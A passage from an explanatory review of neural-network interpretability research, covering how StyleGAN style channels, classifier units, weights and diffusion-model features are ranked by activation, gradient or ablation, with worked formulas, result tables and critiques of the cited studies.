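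The style channels are a linear function of w, so they contain no information that w lacks. Their higher scores mean that one attribute is more often tied to one number than in w. The scores are based on predicting attributes from the channels, so they don't measure whether changing a channel changes the image.

### Ranking by gradient

To find channels that act on one part of the picture, Wu and colleagues computed the gradient of the image with respect to each channel. This is the rate at which each part of the image changes when the channel changes very slightly. They divided each of 1,000 images into 32 by 32 cells and used a segmentation network to label the cells as hair, mouth and so on. For channel u, region c and an image with style values s, the overlap is

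$$OC^s_{u,c} = \frac{|(G^s_u > t^s_{u,c}) \cap M^s_c|}{|M^s_c|^d}$$

G is the gradient map, M is the set of cells in the region, and vertical bars denote the number of cells in a set. The threshold t is chosen to keep exactly as many cells of G as the region contains. The exponent d, set to 2, gives more weight to small regions.

The exponent also corrects for overlap that occurs by chance. A randomly placed mask of the same size as the region would cover about 29% of a hair region of 300 cells, but only 2% of a mouth of 20 cells. With d = 2, random placement gives an average score of 1/1,024 for a region of any size. A channel whose mask covers 240 of the 300 hair cells scores 240/300² = 0.0027, or 2.7 times the chance level. One that covers 10 of the 20 mouth cells scores 10/20² = 0.025, about 26 times the chance level.

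A channel counted as locally active if the same region had the highest overlap in most of the 1,000 images and no other region had the highest overlap more than half as often.

| Generator | Feature-map channels | Locally active | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% | Clothes, hair |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% | Bed |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% | Windows, wheels |

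Most of these channels were in the middle layers, with hardly any in the early or late ones. None of the 3,040 colour-output channels of the face model had a local effect. Adding random noise to them changed colours but not shapes.

The lower count for bedrooms may come partly from the rule. Nearly every portrait has hair and a mouth, but many bedrooms have no visible lamp. A channel that affects only lamps can't have lamp as its top region in most images, even if it controls them precisely.

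The gradient mask is always the same size as the region, however faint the channel's effect, so the score measures where a channel acts and not how much it changes. The researchers altered the highest-ranked channels for each of nine regions of a portrait and inspected the images. They judged that 37 of the 45 channels in the top five per region controlled something meaningful, compared with 103 of the 180 in the top twenty. The judgements were subjective, but the falling share suggests that many of the 1,871 channels have no effect that a person could easily name.

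Unlike an activation map, a gradient is causal evidence, because it measures how the later layers respond to a change. But it holds only for small changes around one image. In the earlier toy formula, the term 2·max(a3, a4) has a gradient of zero with respect to a3 when a3 is 3 and a4 is 5, but raising a3 to 10 would add 10 to the score.

### Ranking from example images

The gradient method needs a region, so it is little help to someone looking for the channel that controls a smile or gray hair. For such attributes, Wu and colleagues collected images that show the attribute and looked for channels with unusual values in them. They first expressed each channel's value in an example as a distance from its average over all generated images, in standard deviations:

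$$\delta^e = \frac{s^e - \mu^p}{\sigma^p} \qquad\qquad \theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

μ^p and σ^p are the channel's mean and standard deviation over all generated images. For channel u, μ^e_u and σ^e_u are the mean and standard deviation of δ over the examples. A channel that is on average 1.5 standard deviations above normal, with a spread of 0.5, gets a θ of 3. A channel that averages 3 standard deviations above normal, with a spread of 2, gets a θ of only 1.5 because its value varies more across the examples.

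Ranking channels by activation statistics can pick out the wrong ones. If most of the people with gray hair in the examples also wear glasses, the glasses channels will have unusual values too. The researchers therefore used θ only to find candidates. For each of 26 attributes, they took 1,000 strong examples, ranked the feature-map channels, then altered the top 30 and looked at the results.

For 16 of the 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself. The top-ranked channel did so for 14 of those 16, or 54% of all 26. The exceptions were sideburns, where the controlling channel ranked second, and hats, where it ranked seventh.

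The same channel ranked first for both black and blond hair, since θ ignores the direction of the deviation and the two colours lie at opposite ends of one scale. Most of the ten failures involved attributes that tend to occur with others, such as high cheekbones with smiling. The "young" attribute had no channel of its own, but wrinkles, glasses and gray hair did. The example ranking found no channel for arched or bushy eyebrows, but the gradient method found one for each.

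The ranking may work with far fewer images. For smiles, sideburns and gray hair, the researchers repeated it with random sets of 10, 20 or 30 images and counted a success if the top five included a channel they had already confirmed. The success rate was above 92% when they used 20 images and ranked only channels active in the relevant region.

*Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) describes a later variant that adds counterexamples to deal with correlated attributes in a StyleGAN2 trained on monkey faces. To find channels for an open mouth, the researchers measured each expression relative to a neutral face, then took each channel's average θ over expressions with an open mouth and subtracted its average over expressions without one. For example, a channel that averages 4 for yawns and screams but 3.5 for blinks gets 0.5, while one that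 averages 2.5 and 0.3 gets 2.2 and ranks higher.

Changing the top five mouth channels opened and closed the mouth, and changing the top five eye channels did the same for the eyes. Some individual channels also had a specific effect, such as changing eye direction. But the main test changed five channels at a time, so it doesn't show that each one contributes.

### Measuring side effects

A channel that turns hair gray is less useful if it also ages the face. Wu and colleagues measured such side effects with a score they call Attribute Dependency. They altered images until a classifier's score for the target attribute t had changed by a set amount, then checked how far the scores l_i for k other attributes had moved:

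$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Dividing each score's change by σ, its standard deviation, puts the attributes on one scale. If three other attributes change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, the mean-AD is 0.2 and the max-AD, which is the largest of the changes, is 0.3.

The comparison covered gender, gray hair and lipstick, with 3,000 images. One rival method, GANSpace, edits images by moving the generator's internal values along the directions in which they vary most. The other, InterFaceGAN, moves w away from a boundary fitted between images with and without the attribute. Changing a single style channel gave lower mean-AD and max-AD than either rival for all three attributes. It also changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network.

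The researchers had already found a good single channel for all three attributes, so the result gives no evidence about the ten attributes without one. The classifiers also made mistakes. The lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man's face, presumably because it had rarely seen any in training. To deal with this, Wu and colleagues used changes in the scores instead of the scores themselves, and measured how much the scores moved when only the generator's noise inputs changed.

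### Channels that change a classifier's decision

Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, ranked style channels directly by the effect of changing them. Their aim was to explain an image classifier, for example by finding which features make it judge a face to be young. The search, called AttFind, works as follows:

1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to the target class, such as faces it judges to be old.
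2. In each image, raise and lower every style channel in turn, regenerate the image and record how the score for the target class changes.
3. Average the changes over the images. Discard any channel that raises the score in both directions, and select the channel and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the images in which the selected channel had a large effect, and repeat step 3 with the rest until there are enough channels or no images left.

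The average in step 3 can serve as an estimate of the average causal effect, measured here on a classifier's score instead of the number of tree pixels. Step 4 helps avoid selecting near-duplicate channels. If five channels all remove glasses, the first one selected accounts for most of the images in which glasses matter, so the other four become less likely to be selected. The search takes a lot of computation, since a model with 9,088 channels needs 18,176 altered versions of each image.

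An ordinary StyleGAN2 may not draw the details that a classifier relies on, so Lang and colleagues trained their generator together with the classifier. They penalized differences between the classifier's outputs for an original image and its reconstruction. They then used 1,000 images per classifier to measure how often changing up to ten of the top channels reversed the classifier's decision.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, ordinary training | AttFind, trained with the classifier |
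|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased or healthy retina | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

On faces, nearly all the improvement came from choosing channels by their effect instead of by their values in example images. On retinas, the choice of channels made no difference without the special training, because the ordinary generator drew only healthy eyes. The comparison favours AttFind because AttFind selects channels by the same score that the test uses.

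A channel could also change a classifier's output through an effect too slight or too erratic for people to recognize. To check for this, the researchers showed people animations of images changing as a channel was adjusted. Two animations on the left showed the effect of one channel, and people had to choose which of two on the right showed the same channel, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

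| Classifier | Correct, Wu and colleagues' ranking | Correct, AttFind |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

For leaves, people recognized the channels from the example ranking 91% of the time, but those channels reversed only 14.6% of the classifier's decisions. The channels changed the picture clearly and consistently, but mostly in ways that had little effect on the classifier's output.

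A second group described each change in one to four words. For all but one of the AttFind channels, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top channel in the age classifier. This was true of fewer than half the channels from the other ranking.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) says the method needs a new GAN for each classifier, finds only a limited range of attributes and suits single objects better than whole scenes. Researchers have applied the method to photographs of eyes and to chest X-rays, but *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, notes that it was not designed to infer causality. Changing a channel shows which features affect the classifier's score, but it doesn't show whether those features have anything to do with the disease.

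### Do the same channels matter in every image?

Computing a gradient takes much less computation than AttFind's exhaustive search, and recent work has used gradients to shorten the list of channels to test. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) calculated how sensitive a face classifier's score was to each of 9,088 style channels. They then changed the most sensitive channels by a fixed, visible amount and measured how far the score fell.

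| Screening method | Average fall in score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 5.5 seconds |
| Gradient averaged over ten noisy copies | 0.58 | 5.8 seconds |
| A small step in each channel, one at a time | 0.06 | 139.5 seconds |

The standard deviations for the two gradient methods were 1.23 and 1.29, more than twice the averages. A high gradient therefore helps narrow down the channels but doesn't reliably predict the effect of a larger change. The result for small steps is odd, since they approximate the same gradient. Perhaps the steps were too small to give reliable measurements.

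Chen and colleagues then studied two classifiers that detect glasses, using 88 generated faces for each. They called a channel influential in an image if changing it cut the classifier's score by at least 40%. For the first classifier, a ResNet-50, there were 548 influential changes involving 236 channels, of which 94 were influential in more than one image. For the second, a vision transformer, there were 524 involving 450 channels, of which only 60 were influential in more than one image. Averaging over many images would rank most of these channels low, even though each had a large effect on at least one face.

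The researchers also used a vision-language model to judge whether each recurring channel altered the glasses or something irrelevant, such as the eyebrows. The two groups total 104 channels for the ResNet and 95 for the transformer, but the researchers had selected only 94 and 60, so some channels must be in both groups, presumably because they altered the glasses in some faces and something else in others.

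Other evidence suggests more consistency. In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) trained a network to change a face's pose and expression by adjusting the 4,928 style channels of a smaller StyleGAN2. For each of ten edits, they listed the 50 channels that the network changed most. Together, the lists contained only 94 different channels out of a possible 500. However, all ten edits started from the same face, and the lists rank channels by how much the network changed them, which may not match how much each channel affects the image.

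In a further test, He and colleagues came closer to measuring effects by cancelling the network's adjustments in some layers and keeping them in others. The edited faces matched the intended pose best when only the first three convolutional layers were adjusted, with an error of 0.67, compared to 0.99 for the first eight. But the error in expression rose from 0.016 to 0.028. Adjusting only later layers sometimes tore the face apart. The channels that control pose and expression therefore seem to be partly in different layers, although this test can't separate the channels within a layer.

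Many channels also have similar effects. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) counts more than 300 channels that control hair and more than 180 for ears or background. Its method searches for a small, varied set by giving a channel less value if it resembles one already chosen. Wu and colleagues had argued that the several channels they confirmed for bangs were not redundant, because each controlled a different style. But they acknowledged that their list of local channels may include some with similar effects, such as changing the size of the lips.

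In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this selection method to teach a diffusion model the effects of StyleGAN2's channels. They change one channel, record how the StyleGAN2 image changes, and train a network to produce the corresponding change in the diffusion model. Edited photographs of faces had an FID of 26.78, compared with 75.74 for edits made in StyleGAN itself with a common encoder. Sun and colleagues attribute the limits of direct StyleGAN editing to the difficulty of reproducing a real photograph, not to the channels.

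### One style channel or twenty units

Setting a style channel to zero removes one feature map from the next convolution, which is almost the same as ablating a whole unit. The experiments on style channels mostly make milder changes. In the Attribute Dependency tests, Wu and colleagues limited the strength of the changes so that nearly all the altered images still looked realistic. This should usually keep a channel near its normal range, though it doesn't directly limit the channel's value. But in their test of the colour-output channels, the random changes had a standard deviation 15 times the channels' own.

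A style channel also scales its feature map over the entire image, so an edit cannot be limited to a chosen position. Bau and colleagues, by contrast, could force door units on at a single position in a church image. If a style channel's effect is confined to the ears, either the feature is active mainly there or the later layers use it only there.

Single style channels often have a clear effect, whereas Bau and colleagues used sets of twenty units to remove trees. The architecture may explain part of this difference, but the tasks also differ. Ablating tree units has to remove a whole object, while turning black hair blond only changes how it looks, and nobody would expect one of 300 hair channels to remove all the hair.

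Raising a channel until hair turns gray shows that the channel can produce gray hair, but not that the generator uses it to draw gray hair without intervention. The example ranking gives partial evidence that it does, since the channel takes unusual values in those images. A direct test would take faces that already have gray hair, set the channel to its average value and measure how much of the gray remains.

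## Activation and importance in image classifiers and diffusion models

Activation and importance are easy to compare in an image classifier, because an experimenter can remove a unit and count how many more images the network misclassifies. Two groups did this in 2018 and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a classifier depends most on the units that respond mainly to one class of image. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

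$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

The researchers then set units to zero one at a time in three networks and measured how much the loss, or error on test images, increased. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

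Depth may explain part of the negative correlation, because later layers had more selective units and ablating units in early layers did more damage. But when Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, the early layers still had a negative correlation, and the later ones had none.

They measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as snow or wheels, and noted that their results might not extend to features. A GAN's tree and door units are closer to feature units.

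### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not reflect most of what a unit does. One of their examples is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet they trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The images that activate this unit most show beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms.

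Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest drop in accuracy among the 365 classes will be partly due to chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random combinations of the units' signals instead of single units. The worst-hit class then lost less accuracy, so chance can't account for all of the drop from removing single units.

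Zhou and colleagues also found that removing highly selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class it affected most.

They also tested whether activations predict which class will be harmed most. A simple model using each unit's selectivity for every class was right for 38.1% of the units in two networks it was not trained on, and for 38.7% when it used IoU with visual concepts instead. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. Activation is thus a useful guide to a unit's role, though the model was wrong for most units.

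How much a single unit matters also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the layer's channels in each training step, removing any one unit afterwards did much less damage to the class it affected most, and fewer units matched visual concepts. The network had spread the information over more units, as the conference-room generator may have done with chairs.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises a different objection, that removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from their results that networks don't need class-selective units and sometimes do better without them. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*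 (2023), selectivity does matter for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

### Four units for ski resorts

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed sets of units from VGG-16, a classifier trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places. They used training images to rank the units and separate images to measure the effect of removing sets of them.

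| Units removed | Ski resorts against other places (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for ski resorts, the network could barely recognize them, but its overall accuracy at classifying places was almost unchanged. It still recognized ski resorts, but little else, when only those 20 units were left. Other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

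Bau and colleagues used ablation to find the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts, then looked up their labels, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a search by activation would have found these units.

The activations of units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had a higher IoU with visual concepts than those of units important to one class or none. This makes sense if concepts such as snow and trees help to identify many kinds of place. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that IoU predicted damage to the worst-hit class less well than selectivity did. They suggested that the contributions of concept units are spread over many classes.

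A unit's importance therefore depends on which output the experimenter measures, and this is also true in a GAN. Ablating twenty tree units removed over half of the tree pixels while the images stayed about as realistic, so those units would have seemed unimportant if judged by realism alone.

Finding no effect means less in a classifier than in a generator, though. A classifier's accuracy changes only when its top answer changes, so a unit can shift the scores of many classes without affecting accuracy. A generator outputs every pixel, so even a slight change can be measured.

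### Do large weights mark the important connections?

Engineers often shrink networks by deleting the smallest weights, assuming that large weights matter more. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested this assumption in three image classifiers. They use "neuron" to mean a single connection weight, so their results don't directly concern whole units.

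They ranked the weights once by absolute size and once by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero on its own. Their measure of agreement is

$$R_m = \frac{O_m - O_{m-1}}{N_m - N_{m-1}}$$

where N_m is the number of weights in the first m tenths of a ranking. O_m counts the weights that belong to both of two sets, the N_m largest weights and the N_m weights whose removal did the most damage. For the top tenth of each ranking, R is the share of the most damaging weights that are also among the largest. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly over 25%, compared with 10% expected by chance.

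Chen and colleagues report lower values for the other tenths, but the formula can't have produced them. Both sets eventually contain every weight, so the ten values must average 1, which is impossible if the highest is about 0.25. The researchers probably compared each tenth of one ranking with the same tenth of the other, which gives the same result as the formula for the top tenth.

Even that result may understate the agreement. With 6,000 test images, accuracy can take only 6,001 values. Many weights in a large network must therefore tie, and much of the order in the ranking is due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking by ablation is noisier in their larger networks.

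Weight size was a better guide to which groups of weights mattered. Chen and colleagues added the same small amount to every weight in one tenth of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 45.2 points when they changed the largest tenth, 1.3 points for the smallest and 6.3 points for a random tenth. When they instead removed a tenth and retrained the rest, the classifiers recovered from losing any tenth except the largest. In the two larger classifiers, most of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights.

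Weights can therefore matter greatly as a group even if removing just one usually changes little. Redundancy would produce this pattern, as it did in the earlier toy example with two interchangeable activations.

For whole units, weight size seems more reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted how much removing it would damage both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance. Rankings by activation ignore weights, so the strongest activation in the toy example could have no effect. However, that activation had no effect because of the weight on its output, while these studies measured the weights on a unit's inputs.

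### Suppressing and amplifying features in a diffusion model

A diffusion model removes noise from an image in many steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise that remains, usually guided by a written prompt.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, tried to stop the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing nudity. They used activation to choose what to suppress and tested that choice in both directions, much as Bau and colleagues had with ablation and insertion.

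Their "neurons" are features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature m gets the score

$$\Delta\text{WFS}(m) = f_s(m)\,\mu_s(m) - f_n(m)\,\mu_n(m)$$

where f is how often the feature is active, μ is its mean activation, and s and n stand for prompts with and without sexual content. For example, a feature that is active 80% of the time with a mean of 2 for sexual prompts, and 10% of the time with a mean of 1 for the others, scores 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5.

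The researchers chose the layer by measuring how strongly words in the prompt influence one another there, which suggests that the layer is in the part of the model that processes the prompt. If so, the features represent what the user asked for, whereas a GAN's units help draw the picture.

They ran the model on a standard set of risky prompts and used an automatic detector to count body parts, including feet and armpits.

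| Intervention | Body parts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 646 |
| Random features suppressed | 598 |
| Selected features suppressed | 17 |
| Selected features suppressed, related features protected | 5 |
| Selected features amplified | 691 |

The protected version, which is the full OrthoEraser method, limits side effects on other features. The researchers first removed the selected features and recorded which others changed most. They then altered the layer's activations h as follows:

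$$\tilde{h} = h - \lambda (I - P)\,d$$

Here d is the combined signal of the selected features, and P picks out the part of d that overlaps with the protected features. The method subtracts only the rest of d, which leaves the protected directions unchanged. With λ = 3, it subtracts three times that remainder, so the drop to 5 comes from a stronger intervention than setting features to zero.

The figure of 17 is closer to the result of an ordinary ablation, but it may not come from a separate experiment. The paper reports the same detection count and the same values for both image-quality scores for plain suppression as for SNCE, an earlier method that alters one or a few neurons.

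Suppressing the selected features removed far more detections of nudity than suppressing an equally large random set, which is good evidence that the model uses them to produce nudity. The evidence from amplification is much weaker. Amplifying the selected features added 45 detections, about the same as the 48 that disappeared when the researchers suppressed random features, and they report no test of amplifying random ones. The prompts also already tended to produce nudity. Amplifying the features for prompts about landscapes or furniture, for example, would better test whether they can produce it by themselves.

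A later experiment suggests that changing randomly chosen neurons can also have a large effect. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) locates neurons linked to a concept and retrains them to erase it. This scored 96.8 for erasure, but retraining an equal number of random neurons scored 67.1, so much of the erasure did not depend on finding the right neurons.

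Setting the located neurons' weights to zero, without retraining, scored 87.5. But prompts designed to bring the concept back succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% after retraining. The model could evidently still draw the concept without those neurons, just as the conference-room generator could still draw chairs.

### The strongest channels in diffusion transformers

Many recent diffusion models use transformers, and a few of their channels have far larger activations than the rest. In Stable Diffusion 3, one of 1,536 channels reaches about 150 at every position in the image. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that this channel's value was nearly the same for 1,000 different prompts, so it can't carry much information about what to draw.

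Setting the strongest channel to zero in a single block of layers left the objects and layout the same but made fine details such as eyes and hair worse. The altered image scored higher than the original in only 2.8% and 7.8% of cases on two automatic measures of detail. On two measures of how well the image matched the prompt, it scored higher about half the time. Here, strong activation indicated importance for detail but not for objects. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern.

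Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary channels had almost no effect. However, this control matched the number of channels but not the size of the change. Removing an activation of 150 changes the layer far more than removing a typical one.

Turri and colleagues zeroed larger sets of strong channels, in every layer and at every step, and found that the images also matched their prompts less well. To test what the channels carry, they then generated two images from different prompts and copied 1,024 channels from one to the other, only in the region of the main subject. The score below is the product of the result's similarities to the two original images, so it is high only if the result resembles both.

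| Model | Strongest channels | Weakest channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 20.1 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.2 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| SANA1.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 16.0 |

Turri and colleagues conclude that the strongest channels carry the most relevant information, but on this measure that is clearly true only for Qwen-Image. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, the choice of channels made almost no difference.

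The researchers also used FLUX.2-klein for their closest look at where the strong channels activate. The 12 strongest channels outlined the main subject much better than the 12 weakest, with a mean IoU of about 0.5 at best, compared with 0.2. Yet copying the strongest channels transferred the subject no better than copying the weakest. The copying test used 1,024 channels rather than 12, which may be enough to carry the subject whichever channels are copied. Repeating it with only 12 would show whether the channels that best outline the subject also do more to produce it.
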